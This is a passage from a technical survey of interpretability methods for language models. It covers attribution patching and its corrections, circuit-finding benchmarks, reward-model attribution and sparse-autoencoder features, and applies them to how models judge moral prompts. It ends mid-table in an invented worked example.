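Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, split the error into two parts:

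$$\Delta - \hat{\Delta} = \tfrac{1}{2}\, \delta^\top H \delta + \Phi(\delta)$$

$H$ contains the second derivatives of the contrast, which describe how its slope changes, and $\Phi$ is the remainder. Suppose the second derivative for the head in the example is −0.05. The $H$ term is then $\tfrac{1}{2} \times (-0.05) \times (-2)^2 = -0.1$. Adding it to the estimate of −0.2 gives −0.3, the exact effect. Computing this correction for a component takes one extra backward pass.

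The remainder grows with the cube of the size of $\delta$, so the correction can be inaccurate when the two runs differ a lot. Zhang and Wang therefore also divide the change into five smaller steps and correct each one. They tested 14 combinations of model and task. For each, they measured the average error for the five components with the largest exact effects, as a percentage of the range of those effects. The table shows seven of the combinations.

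| Model and task | Attribution patching | Corrected once | Corrected in five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 |
| Llama-3.1 8B, names | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| Llama-3.1 8B, comparing numbers | 19.5 | 7.8 | 6.5 |
| Gemma-2 2B, facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 |
| Llama-3.1 8B, facts | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 |
| Gemma-2 9B, facts | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 |

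The correction nearly eliminates the error for names in GPT-2 and Llama, but it barely helps when the model completes a factual statement. For Pythia-410M, a single correction more than doubled the error. Nobody has published these measurements for moral prompts, and the results vary so much between tasks that it is risky to assume the errors there would be small.

Most of the error came from the rest of the network, not from the component. Zhang and Wang found almost no correlation between the curvature of a neuron's own activation function and the curvature of the final answer, and correcting with the neuron's own curvature produced errors of more than 750 per cent. GIM, a modified backward pass by Edin and colleagues, had done well in deletion tests on words, but it was less accurate than plain attribution patching on 12 of the 13 tasks Zhang and Wang tried, so a method that scores words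 well may not do the same for attention heads. They point out that GIM's designers had a different goal, which was to find connections that together reproduce a model's behaviour.

A large correction relative to the estimate can signal that the estimate is unreliable. In the example, the ratio is 0.1 / 0.2 = 0.5, and Zhang and Wang suggest treating an estimate with suspicion when the ratio is above 0.3. In Pythia-410M, this rule flagged 89 per cent of the estimates that were off by more than half, but only 36 per cent of the estimates it flagged were that far off. An attention head in GPT-2 that detects repeated words ranked 7th by exact patching but 27th by the estimate. The rule flagged the head's estimate, and the correction moved the head up to 12th.

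### Borrowing from exact measurements

The latest approach avoids second derivatives. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, noticed that on a single prompt, the errors for many components have the same sign. They patch a small, representative sample of components exactly, take the median error and add it to all the estimates they have not checked. If the sampled errors were −0.03, −0.02 and −0.01, every unchecked estimate would go down by 0.02. They use their remaining exact tests on the components with the largest estimates.

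Correcting the gradient estimates with errors measured on a sample of neurons lowered the average error in Gemma-2 9B by 17 to 26 per cent, compared with using the same computing time to measure only the neurons with the largest estimates. This took 256 exact measurements per layer of 14,336 neurons. The sample has to be representative. When Zhang and colleagues used the median error from the largest components instead, the result was worse than no correction in eight of nine settings.

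They also tried learning each component's typical error from earlier prompts. This cut the error in the components' average effects by 75 to 79 per cent for factual statements, but increased it by 52 per cent for the name task in Qwen2.5-7B. The method depends on a component making similar errors from one prompt to the next, which is more likely when all the prompts follow a template. Moral cases vary more in wording and content, so a correction learned from cases of theft might not work for broken promises.

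### Which methods find the right components?

Besides accurate scores for single components, researchers often want a circuit, a small set of components and connections that accounts for a behaviour. Mueller and colleagues built their benchmark to compare methods for finding circuits. It has four tasks: completing sentences with the right name, adding and subtracting, answering multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, and answering school science questions. The models are GPT-2 Small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B, Llama-3.1 8B and a small model that the researchers trained to contain a known circuit.

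To test a circuit, they keep its connections and replace everything else with activity from the second prompt. The circuit's faithfulness is the share of the contrast that survives. In the medicine example, the contrast is 0.7 for the full model and −0.5 when everything comes from the "healthy" prompt. If a circuit produces a contrast of 0.4, its faithfulness is

$$\frac{0.4 - (-0.5)}{0.7 - (-0.5)} = 0.75$$

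They repeat this for circuits of different sizes, from 0.1 per cent of the connections upwards. The score is how far the results are from 1 on average, so 0 is the best possible. The table gives three examples.

| How the method scores connections | GPT-2, names | Qwen-2.5, names | Qwen-2.5, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Exact activation patching | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
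| Attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| Attribution patching with IG | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 |

Attribution patching with IG averages the gradient over five points between the two prompts. It was the best method overall, which is surprising given IG's poor results with word scores. The baseline may be part of the reason, since the path here starts from the embeddings of a real prompt that differs in only a few words, rather than from a row of zeros.

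Exact patching did worse than its approximation in two of these three cases. Mueller and colleagues ran it on fewer examples because it was so slow, and that may have hurt its results. Exact patching also tests one connection at a time, while evaluating a circuit involves removing thousands at once. If two connections carry the same information, cutting either one alone does nothing, so exact patching correctly gives both a low score. But a circuit that leaves out both will fail.

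A public competition used the same benchmark later that year. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report that averaging the scores of several methods helped, as did discarding connections whose scores were positive for some examples and negative for others. No entry won on every measure. Discarding these connections could be harmful with moral prompts, because the same consideration can count for an act in one case and against it in another. A connection that reflected this dependence would change sign and might be discarded as noise.

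### Is patching a sound yardstick?

These comparisons assume that a circuit with a higher faithfulness score is a better account of the model. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* using pairs of equal-sized circuits. They scored each circuit by how closely its predicted probabilities matched the full model's, then measured how often it gave the model's answers on new prompts. Among circuits found by four discovery methods, the better-scoring circuit gave the model's answers less often in 13 to 24 per cent of pairs, depending on the method.

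Some disagreement is natural, because two circuits can match the probabilities about equally well and still rank different answers first. But the result also depended on what replaced the rest of the network. In a task about completing acronyms, Geng and colleagues compared circuits they had made by editing a known one. The worse circuit scored higher in 7.8 per cent of pairs when the replacements came from other prompts and in 33.8 per cent when they were zeros. Replacing the rest of the network alters the inputs to a circuit's components, and a circuit can score well because it works well with those altered inputs. When the researchers restored some of the original signals in 100 selected cases where the worse circuit had scored higher, the better circuit scored higher in 96.

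Patching a single component disturbs the model much less. But the patched run still combines an attention head's output from a prompt about a healthy child with everything else the model computed for a prompt about a dying one, and no prompt would produce that combination.

### Looking for a variable

The benchmark's other half tests whether a method can find where a model stores a particular quantity. Mueller and colleagues write down a simple procedure that the model might follow. For 17 + 25, the procedure adds 7 and 5, carries a 1 and gets 42. They then copy part of a hidden state from the run on 30 + 47, which has no carry, into the run on 17 + 25. If that part holds the carried digit and nothing else, the model should answer 32.

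The main question is how to divide up the hidden state. One option is to use its entries, which Mueller and colleagues call neurons. Another is to use the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that rewrites a hidden state as a sum of a few learned vectors. A third method, distributed alignment search, trains a set of directions using the expected answers. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the copied part had exactly the expected effect in Llama-3.1 8B, averaged over layers.

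| What the method looks for | Trained directions | Neurons | SAE features | Whole hidden state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the right answer (science questions) | 74 | 69 | 55 | 47 |
| A city's continent | 75 | 68 | 64 | 53 |
| The carried digit | 54 | 47 | 38 | 35 |

SAE features did no better than neurons at this, and their averages over layers were worse in every comparison, sometimes only slightly. No method did well on the carried digit, and Mueller and colleagues think these models may not use one.

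In the competition, one team improved on the trained directions with non-linear transformations, raising the figure for continents from 75 to 84. Arad and colleagues warn that such flexible methods can find almost any variable, including ones the model does not use. An analyst using one to look for "harm to the owner" might find it even if the model does not use that variable. The test also needs a known procedure to compare the model against. Arithmetic has one, but nobody can write down the correct steps for getting from a prompt about a dying child to the answer "justified".

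### Relevance instead of plain gradients

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, improved attribution patching by changing its backward pass. Their method, RelP, comes from relevance propagation and, like GIM, treats the divisors in normalisation as constants and halves the gradient wherever the network multiplies two quantities. It also treats attention weights as constants, so its scores leave out effects that come from changing those weights. The score is the resulting gradient multiplied by the difference in activity. RelP takes one backward pass, compared with ten for the version of IG they tested, and they report that it is the best attribution method on Mueller and colleagues' benchmark.

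In Llama-3.1 8B, about 200 neurons were enough to reproduce the model's behaviour on subject-verb agreement almost perfectly. This puts neurons on par with SAE features, which many researchers had thought necessary for small circuits. Taking neurons to be the values inside each feed-forward block, rather than the block's output, made the circuits about a hundred times smaller.

Arora and colleagues also studied how the model names the capital of the state that contains Dallas. They found neurons whose automatically generated descriptions referred to Texas. When they suppressed these neurons, the model named the capitals of other states. Word scores could not have found this step, because the word "Texas" does not occur in the question. This gives some hope that neuron scores might also find considerations that a moral prompt leaves unstated, such as the owner's loss of the medicine. But the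 researchers knew to look for Texas, because it is the step between Dallas and Austin. They also picked the 23 neurons in their diagram by hand from 257 with high scores.

### Preference judgments

Nearly all of this work uses questions with right answers. One exception is *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026), which studied Skywork and ArmoRM, two reward models based on Llama 8B. A reward model gives a chatbot's reply a single score that stands in for human approval. Developers use these scores to train chatbots, so a reward model's preferences affect how the chatbot behaves.

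A reward model multiplies its final hidden state $h$ by a fixed vector $w$. The final hidden state is a sum of what each attention block and feed-forward block has added, so (apart from a last rescaling) the reward is also a sum:

$$r = w \cdot h_{\text{embed}} + \sum_{\ell} \left( w \cdot \text{attn}_\ell + w \cdot \text{ff}_\ell \right) + b$$

Each term is a block's direct contribution to the reward. Nadaf calls this attribution, but it is a projection onto the output head, not a gradient through the network, so it leaves out how the block affects later blocks.

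Nadaf compared the contributions with exact patching. For one pair of replies in each of three categories, he copied the activity of each of the 64 blocks from the run on the rejected reply into the run on the preferred one. He then ranked the blocks by each measure and calculated the correlation between the two rankings, where 1 means the same order and −1 means the reverse order.

| Category of the pair | Skywork | ArmoRM |
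|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | −0.445 | −0.282 |
| Correctness | −0.255 | +0.125 |
| Safety | −0.067 | +0.075 |
| Average | −0.256 | −0.027 |

A large contribution did not predict a large patching effect in either model. On the helpfulness pair, Skywork's last three feed-forward blocks had the largest contributions, but its first two feed-forward blocks and first attention block had the largest patching effects. On the correctness pair, attention blocks in the middle of the network had the largest patching effects.

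The evidence for these two lists is uneven. The last feed-forward block was among the ten largest contributors in at least 192 of 200 pairs for every category and both models, but the patching results, and therefore the correlations, come from only one pair per category. These pairs are also far from minimal, because two replies to the same question differ in most of their words. The largest patching effect in Skywork was 30.3 reward units, although preferred and rejected replies in that category differ by only 6.4 on average. Copying the first block's activity may therefore have given the model an incoherent mixture of two texts instead of a slightly worse reply.

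The results also don't show that attribution patching would fail on reward models. It uses gradients that pass through the later layers, so its score for an early block can include that block's effect on those layers. On the tasks that Zhang and Wang studied, its rankings agreed moderately well with those from exact patching, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.72 by a related measure.

### Contribution and necessity

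Nadaf attributes the disagreement to redundancy, though he did not test this. An invented example shows how redundancy could cause it. An early block has an activity of 3 for the preferred reply and 0 for the rejected one, but adds nothing directly to the reward. A late block takes this activity as input and adds the same amount to the reward. A backup block one layer later adds whatever is missing, which is normally nothing. The preferred reply therefore gets a reward of 3.

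| Block | Contribution to the reward | Change in the reward after patching |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 0 | −3 |
| Late | 3 | 0 |
| Backup | 0 | 0 |

Both columns are correct, but they rank the blocks in opposite orders. The late block supplies the whole reward but isn't necessary, because the backup block adds 3 when the late block adds 0. The early block is necessary even though it adds nothing itself.

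Attribution patching would reproduce the right-hand column here. Raising the late block's activity by 1 adds 1 to the reward directly and removes 1 through the backup block, so the late block's gradient is zero. The estimate fails if the backup has a threshold, for example if it only tops the amount up to 2. At the late block's normal value of 3, the backup is inactive, so the gradient is 1 and the estimated effect of patching the late block to zero is −3. The reward actually falls by only 1, because the backup supplies 2.

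These differences matter to anyone who wants to change a model. A developer who found that the late block supplied the whole reward for flattering replies might retrain that block, but the backup would then restore the reward. The developer could have foreseen this by patching the late block alone, but that test would also have made the block look irrelevant. An auditor could discover the block's role only by patching it together with the backup, which lowers the reward by the full 3.

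## Can internal features tell a moral consideration from a cue word?

Activation patching can show that an attention head affects the model's verdict on the medicine theft, but not what information the head carries. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) might help, because it splits a hidden state into parts that people can label. In Mueller and colleagues' benchmark, SAE features did no better than neurons at isolating known variables. But nobody has a list of the variables in a moral judgment, so a method that suggests candidates could be useful even if it isolates them imperfectly.

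### From a hidden state to labelled features

Researchers train an SAE on the hidden states of one layer of a model. It rewrites each hidden state $x$ as a weighted sum:

$$x = \sum_i f_i\, v_i + b + \varepsilon$$

Each $v_i$ is a feature, a direction that the SAE learned in training. The activation $f_i$ is the amount of that direction in the hidden state, $b$ is a constant, and the error $\varepsilon$ is the part of the hidden state that the other terms leave out. For each token, almost all the activations are zero. A TopK SAE enforces this by giving every feature a score, keeping the $k$ highest and setting the rest to zero. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) studied public SAEs that keep only 16 of their 32,768 features at each token.

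Features have no names after training, so researchers label each one by collecting the texts that activate it most and asking a person or a language model what the texts have in common. A feature whose top texts are about burglars, shoplifters and embezzlers might be labeled "theft". In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) searched 50,000 web documents for each feature, extracted the text within 64 tokens on either side of the strongest activation, and had GPT-5.1 write a description, which people then checked. A label made this way describes when a feature is active, which may differ from how the feature affects the answer.

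### A share for each feature

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, apply attribution patching to features. Let $g$ be the gradient of the answer contrast with respect to the hidden state, and let $f_i$ and $f_i'$ be a feature's activations on the "dying" and "healthy" prompts. Raising the activation moves the hidden state along $v_i$, so the contrast changes at the rate $g \cdot v_i$. The estimated effect of replacing one activation with the other is

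$$S_i = (g \cdot v_i)(f_i' - f_i)$$

Suppose a feature labelled "serious illness" has an activation of 4 on the "dying" prompt and 1 on the "healthy" prompt, and $g \cdot v_i$ is 0.2. Its share is $0.2 \times (-3) = -0.6$. The error also gets a share, and all the shares add up to the gradient estimate for the whole hidden state. A large share for the error means the features leave out much of what moved the answer. Marks and colleagues mostly used a version with IG, which averages the gradient over ten points, because the single gradient underestimated effects in the early layers.

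Unlike a word score, a feature can represent something that no word states. The hidden state at "Stealing" might contain a feature for the owner's loss. Features could also split up the score for "medicine", which combined need, property, legality and association in one number. If each had its own feature, an analyst could see how much of the score came from each.

Accurate labels can help people correct a classifier that relies on the wrong cue. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish professors from nurses on data in which gender predicted the profession perfectly. On balanced data, the classifier got the profession right only 61.9 per cent of the time, and its answers matched the person's gender 87.4 per cent of the time. Someone then read the labels of the features that contributed to its answers and removed the features irrelevant to the task. Accuracy on profession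 rose to 88.5 per cent, and the match with gender fell to 54.0 per cent, close to chance.

The same method could remove an irrelevant feature, such as one for the day of the week, from a moral judgment. But gender is an easy case, because words such as "he" and "she" signal it reliably. Harm is harder to identify because it takes many forms, and a text can use the word "harm" without describing any.

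### Three explanations for one answer

The prompt "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally" is about a moral matter, calls for a judgment of someone's conduct, and contains a cue word, "morally". A component that affects the answer could be responding to any of these. Liga and colleagues wrote minimal pairs that separate them. The two versions in each pair differ by one to three tokens, and one is better than the other by some standard.

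| Standard | Example |
|---|---|
| Morality | Comforting or mocking a crying child |
| Prudence | Inspecting or forgetting the tent before a camping trip |
| Etiquette | Greeting or avoiding the host at a party |
| Aesthetics | Trimming or hacking the hedges at a mansion |
| Evidence | Verifying or trusting a surprising statistic before citing it |
| None (descriptive) | The harvest after steady rain or severe drought |

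Five annotators, who did not know the intended categories, rated 242 pairs. Liga and colleagues kept the 227 on which at least four annotators chose the intended better version and recognised the intended kind of standard. Eighty of these were moral, 107 involved another norm and 40 were descriptive. On a scale from 0 to 3, the annotators gave the moral pairs an average moral rating of 2.8 and the pairs about other norms 0.2.

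Each phrase appeared in one prompt that ended in "is morally" and another that ended in "is". Every prompt began with the same two sentences, one calling a day at the beach good and the other calling a flat tyre bad, so that the models would continue with an evaluative word even without the cue. The score was the total probability of 14 approving words minus that of 14 disapproving words. The gap is the better version's score minus the worse version's, and it measures how strongly a model prefers the better one. Liga and colleagues studied 14 open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters and wrote down their hypotheses before running any model on the new pairs.

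They had already searched for moral components using 73 other moral pairs and 32 descriptive ones. In Llama-3.2-1B, 442 of the 512 attention heads had significantly larger patching effects on the moral pairs. This does not make most of the heads moral, because almost every head's effect was larger on those pairs. They therefore divided each head's effect on a pair by the total for all heads:

$$\text{share}_{ih} = \frac{|e_{ih}|}{\sum_{h'} |e_{ih'}|}$$

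Here $e_{ih}$ is the effect of head $h$ on pair $i$. Suppose a head has an effect of 0.06 on a moral pair, where all the effects total 0.6, and 0.03 on an etiquette pair, where they total 0.3. The head's effect is twice as large on the moral pair, but its share of the total is 10 per cent on both.

### The same heads for theft and bad manners

For each model, Liga and colleagues took the ten heads that looked most moral in the first search and tested them on the new pairs. With "morally" in the prompt, the heads' share on moral pairs was 1.00 times their share on pairs about other norms (97.5 per cent confidence interval 0.92 to 1.07). Without the word, the ratio was 0.90 (0.84 to 0.96). So the heads that affect moral answers are just as involved when a model judges a rude guest or a careless camper.

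The heads do not depend on the cue word either. Without it, they still had four to five times the share of ten random heads. They don't even require anyone's conduct to be at issue. Liga and colleagues added 58 pairs in which something good or bad happens to a person, such as winning or losing a raffle. Without the cue, the heads had the same share on these pairs as on pairs about norms. With the cue, their share was about halfway between those for norms and for things. (Language models, not people, checked these extra pairs.)

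Liga and colleagues tested whether the models need the heads by replacing the heads' outputs with their averages. With the cue, this removed a median of 23 per cent of the gap on moral pairs and 28 per cent on pairs about other norms. They then used 400 one-sentence scenarios from ETHICS, a benchmark that other researchers wrote. Removing the ten heads reduced the difference in score between acceptable and unacceptable scenarios by 37 to 39 per cent, compared with 1 to 3 per cent for random heads, so the result does not depend on the wording of their own pairs.

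The effect of removing the heads depends somewhat on how the model answers. When models had to choose between "Option A" and "Option B", removing the heads damaged moral choices more than removing any random set of heads in only 6 of the 14 models. One function of the heads may be to turn an evaluation into words such as "good" and "wrong".

### Features that follow the last word

Liga and colleagues also used 14 SAEs covering seven of the models. In each SAE, their first search found between 37 and 222 features whose activation changed more between the versions of a moral pair than between those of a neutral pair. These features may have been responding to the wording of the prompts rather than their moral content, because the moral prompts all ended in "is morally" and the neutral ones in phrases such as "is typically". To test this, the researchers swapped the endings. The table shows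 the average activation of 91 such features in one SAE for Llama-3.2-1B.

| What the prompt is about | Ends in "morally" | Ends in a neutral word |
|---|---|---|
| A moral matter | 0.150 | 0.007 |
| A neutral matter | 0.096 | 0.001 |

A neutral prompt that ends in "morally" activates the features far more than a moral prompt that doesn't. This held for the new pairs in all 14 SAEs. With the cue, the features' activation on descriptive pairs, such as the one about the harvest, was 70 to 99 per cent of their activation on moral pairs. Removing the cue reduced their activation on moral pairs to between 1 and 33 per cent of its level with the cue.

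Ending the sentence in "ethically" activated the features about four fifths as much as ending it in "morally", while "socially" activated them about half as much and "logically" about a third. Starting the sentence with "Morally speaking" and ending it in "is" activated them little more than leaving the cue out did. The features therefore respond mainly to the word at the position where the SAE is applied. Removing the features changed the gap for moral, other normative and descriptive pairs alike.

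An analyst who had seen only the moral prompts could easily have labelled these features "moral judgment". The label would have fitted every example.

### What is specific to morality

The models distinguish moral matters from other kinds. Liga and colleagues had them complete phrases ending in "is a matter of" and compared the probabilities of five standards. The annotators' standard was the most probable for 81 to 92 per cent of the prompts, depending on the model, against 20 per cent by chance.

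This information has a small effect on the verdict. In eight of the smaller models, Liga and colleagues used a Jacobian lens, a linear approximation of the model's remaining layers, to find the direction in the hidden state associated with words such as "morality". Removing this direction, or replacing it with the direction for another norm, weakened the preference for the better version of a moral pair by 2 to 11 per cent in seven of the eight models. Other preferences weakened less or not at all. They derived the direction from the category words rather than the test pairs, so the effect cannot result from selecting a direction that worked on those pairs.

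In a second search, Liga and colleagues looked for features that separate moral pairs from pairs about other norms. For comparison, they counted the features that separate two kinds of norm from two others. The moral distinction had more features in 12 of the 14 SAEs when the prompt included "morally", but in only 3 when it did not. The cue may bring out something specific to morality, or it may just suit the moral pairs best; they could not tell which. They also selected such features on half of the pairs and removed them on the other half, without the cue. This reduced the moral gap by 5 to 10 per cent in 4 of 10 SAEs.

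Moral pairs also tend to differ in topic from other pairs, so Liga and colleagues controlled for topic by writing 23 sets of twins, such as driving off without fastening your child's seatbelt and driving off without fastening your own. The danger is the same, but only the first puts someone else at risk. A classifier trained on hidden states from the main pairs picked out the moral twin 90 per cent of the time. But removing the neurons that best separated moral from other pairs weakened the verdicts on both twins about equally, so these neurons seem to respond more to the kind of danger than to who faces it.

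A consideration can thus be easy to detect in a hidden state and still have little influence on the answer. Similarly, a classifier could identify which of the five standards applied from the output of the ten evaluation heads with 83 per cent accuracy, but did equally well with ten random heads.

### Moral foundations

Yu and colleagues are more optimistic about features. They used Moral Foundations Theory, which sorts moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. For each foundation they collected about 200 short scenarios, along with a control set of breaches of social convention. They computed a direction for each foundation by subtracting one set's average hidden state from another's, then tested the directions on Reddit posts that people had labelled by foundation. In all seven base models, each foundation's direction separated moral posts from the control, though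 sometimes only weakly.

The researchers chose the ten features whose directions were closest to the difference between a moral foundation and the social conventions. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the features for care formed separate groups for physical suffering and emotional distress. These labels are closer to moral considerations than anything a heat map of the prompt could show.

Yu and colleagues then added the features' directions to the hidden state while the models answered a questionnaire about moral foundations. In 17 of 20 combinations of model and foundation, the ten features moved the foundation's score at least as much as the full direction did. This shows that adding the features' directions can change moral answers, but not that the models rely on those features when nobody intervenes.

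Yu and colleagues used social conventions to choose their features, while Liga and colleagues brought in other norms later, to compare the effects of their components. This matters because a direction chosen by a moral contrast can still affect other kinds of judgment. When Liga and colleagues added the difference between moral phrases and phrases about other norms, the models became more likely to call a matter moral. But in prompts without the cue, the same direction lowered every kind of evaluation, including evaluations of things.

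Steering along a moral foundation also shifted political ideology and scores on a general values questionnaire. Yu and colleagues see this as a sign of shared structure, since moral foundations and politics are related in people too. But a direction with broad effects could also produce these shifts. Researchers could test this by adding the "care" features while the model judges bad manners and ugly hedges. If those judgments shifted as much as judgments of cruelty, the label "care" would be too narrow.

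### Counting neurons with ethical labels

Dasdan and colleagues, by contrast, observed Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct without intervening on it. They gave the model 54 moral prompts and used Transluce, a platform that automatically describes individual neurons, to list the active neurons. They then counted those whose descriptions matched a list of ethical terms.

They distinguish four things an audit could measure. Prevalence is how many of the active components have ethical labels, and ranking is how strongly those components are activated relative to the rest. Behaviour is the verdict. Causal contribution, which they did not measure, is how the verdict changes when someone intervenes on the components.

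In every group of prompts, about 5 per cent of the listed neurons had ethical labels. The highest-ranked of these was typically third in the list for versions of the trolley problem, where one person's death would save five, and ninth for the other prompts. But much of this difference came from one neuron, described as responding to ethical dilemmas and utilitarianism. If that neuron is not counted as ethical, the highest-ranked ethical neuron in the trolley prompts was typically sixth or seventh.

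For a prompt about the moral foundations, full of moral vocabulary, the first ethically labelled neuron ranked 78th. This might be because concrete harm activates these neurons more than moral words do. But Transluce's scores cover both the prompt and the reply, so the moral words could have been in the model's reply about the trolley.

| Study | What it compares moral content with | How it intervenes |
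|---|---|---|
| Liga and colleagues | Four other norms and descriptive pairs, with and without the cue | Copies and removes heads; removes features and directions |
| Yu and colleagues | Breaches of social convention | Adds directions and features |
| Dasdan and colleagues | Other neurons active on the same moral prompts | Does not intervene |

None of the three studies found a separate module for moral judgment, and their results are compatible with moral information being spread across components that also do other work. Dasdan and colleagues note that a small share of neurons labelled ethical doesn't imply a small role for ethics, since neurons labelled medical may carry the morally relevant information in a medical dilemma. They also acknowledge that without non-moral prompts for comparison, they cannot say whether 5 per cent is a lot.

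### Why SAEs pick up cue words

Features for reasoning have the same problem as features for morality. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) started with features that were much more active on step-by-step reasoning than on other text. They inserted a few of the tokens that activated each feature most, such as "wait", into text without reasoning. This alone activated 45 to 90 per cent of the features across 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. For the rest, a language model found unrelated texts that activated them and paraphrases of real reasoning that did not, so no feature passed every test.

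Ma and colleagues trace this to the way SAEs limit the number of active features. A common type of SAE penalises activations, which in a simple case shrinks each one by a fixed amount and sets small ones to zero. Suppose a cue has a size of 1 in a single direction, while the reasoning that accompanies it is spread over 100 directions, with 0.1 in each. Both have the same length, since $100 \times 0.1^2 = 1$. If the penalty subtracts 0.2 from every activation, the cue falls to 0.8 and the reasoning falls to zero in every direction. Ma and colleagues prove a general version of this for an idealised SAE, and a similar result for TopK SAEs, the type that Liga and colleagues used. The same bias would favour the cue "morally" over a consideration such as harm to a child, because the cue is the same word every time and the harm can look different in every prompt.

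Training SAEs on single tokens may also be part of the problem. In *Beyond Token Scale*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on the average hidden state of a whole passage instead. They tested whether features could detect backtracking, where a writer abandons one plan and tries another, after cue words such as "wait" were removed. The SAEs trained on tokens detected under 5 per cent of cases, while one trained on passages detected 66 per cent. Passages may also suit moral considerations better, since a consideration often takes a whole sentence to state. However, a feature of a passage cannot be traced to a particular word.

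### When the label and the effect differ

A label that accurately describes when a feature activates may not describe the feature's effect. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do? A Weight-Based Account* (2026) distinguishes the SAE's encoder, which determines which hidden states activate a feature, from its decoder, which determines what the feature adds to the hidden state.

*Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, 2026) reports a feature in a small Qwen model whose effect did not match the texts that most activated it. Those texts contained disclaimers in which the model says it is an AI. Strongly amplifying the feature reduced the rate of such disclaimers in replies to questions about the model's identity from 87.5 per cent to zero. At half that strength, the model sometimes adopted the voice of a contemplative philosopher instead, a difference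 that a test at a single strength would have missed.

They also found that suppressing any one of three features left recipes and repair instructions intact, but suppressing all three sometimes filled them with placeholder text. This happened in 7 of 72 replies, compared with 6 of 2,400 when they disturbed the hidden state by a similar amount in random directions. A feature for the child's need might be redundant in the same way.

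Labels are more reliable for simple features. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, examined features that respond to a single word. Deleting these features lowered the model's logit for that word in 178 of the 208 layers tested. But how much a feature mattered depended on its SAE family. With one family, Llama Scope, the word nearly regained its previous rank 96 to 98 per cent of the time, while features from other families were harder to replace. Two analysts using different SAE families could therefore disagree about whether the model depends on the same kind of feature.

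The direction of a feature's effect can also be unstable. *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (Nourbakhsh, Danilov et al., 2026) looked for features that predict wrong answers to multiple-choice questions and discarded those that mostly tracked the format or the order of the options. The remaining features influenced answers more than random ones did, but they rarely changed which answer the model chose. The direction of their effects was also inconsistent when the researchers changed the format or reordered the options without changing the meaning. A moral consideration may reverse direction when the facts change, but a feature that reverses when only the format changes is a poor candidate for one.

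### What the reconstruction leaves out

The features in Marks and colleagues' SAEs missed between 1 and 15 per cent of the variance in the model's activity, yet deleting this error from the hidden states severely disrupted the model. Researchers therefore usually keep the error in place when they change a feature. As *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) explains, this separates the effect of the change from the damage done by a poor reconstruction, although the edited hidden state may still be one that no prompt would produce.

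A good reconstruction can also miss exactly what distinguishes two prompts. Suppose the hidden states for the two versions of a pair are (10, 1) and (10, −1), and the SAE reconstructs both as (10, 0). It captures 99 per cent of each vector's squared length and none of the difference between them. Liga and colleagues measured this for their pairs with

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\lVert d - \hat{d} \rVert^2}{\lVert d \rVert^2}$$

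where $d$ is the real difference between the two hidden states and $\hat{d}$ is the difference between their reconstructions. In the example, $R^2$ is 0. With the cue, the average was below zero in 13 of their 14 SAEs, which means that assuming no difference at all would have been more accurate. Without the cue, it was between 0.10 and 0.49. The models may therefore represent moral considerations that these SAEs missed, and Liga and colleagues base their main conclusions on the heads for this reason.

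A good reconstruction also does not show that an SAE has found the right features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trained SAEs on artificial data with 3,200 known features. One type reconstructed the data well but recovered only 3 of the features. A TopK SAE recovered nearly all of them in this simple test, but only 43 per cent in a harder one, mostly common features. SAEs would most easily miss considerations that matter in few cases, such as being released from a promise.

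Gradients can also miss the effect of an inactive feature when analysts use them to link features in one layer to features in the next, as attribution graphs do. Suppose a TopK SAE keeps only scores above 1.00, and a feature for the owner's loss has a score of 0.98, so its activation is zero. If a change in an earlier layer raises the score by 0.05, the activation jumps to 1.03, but a graph that includes only the features active before the change would still predict zero.

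Li found that in 74 to 89 per cent of cases, deleting one feature changed which features the next layer's SAE kept. For one pair of SAEs, the standard gradient prediction of the new activations had a median error of 0.739, on a scale where predicting no change scores 1. Adding the predicted changes and then choosing the top features again cut the error to 0.121. Yet these more accurate activations gave worse predictions of the model's choice between singular and plural verbs, because the jumps in feature activations were larger than the change in the model's hidden state. So a consideration that suddenly appears in a list of features may reflect the SAE's cutoff more than a change in the model.

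### Testing a high score on "morally"

A word score for "morally" needs the same controls as a feature. Liga and colleagues found evaluation heads that, at the last token, direct 28 per cent of their attention to "is morally", compared with 15 per cent for the average head. These heads do so about equally for moral pairs and pairs about other norms, so a gradient that passes through them could give "morally" a high score whatever the model is judging.

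Suppose an analyst computes IG scores for "morally" on three pairs, using the difference between approving and disapproving words as the target and the same baseline throughout. The numbers are invented.

| Pair | Better version | Worse version | Difference | Difference for all words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comforting or mocking a child | +0.6 | −0.5 | 1.1 | 2.2 |
| Greeting or avoiding the host | +0.5 | −0.4 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
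| A harvest after rain or drought | +0.4 | −0.3 | 0.7 | 1.4 |

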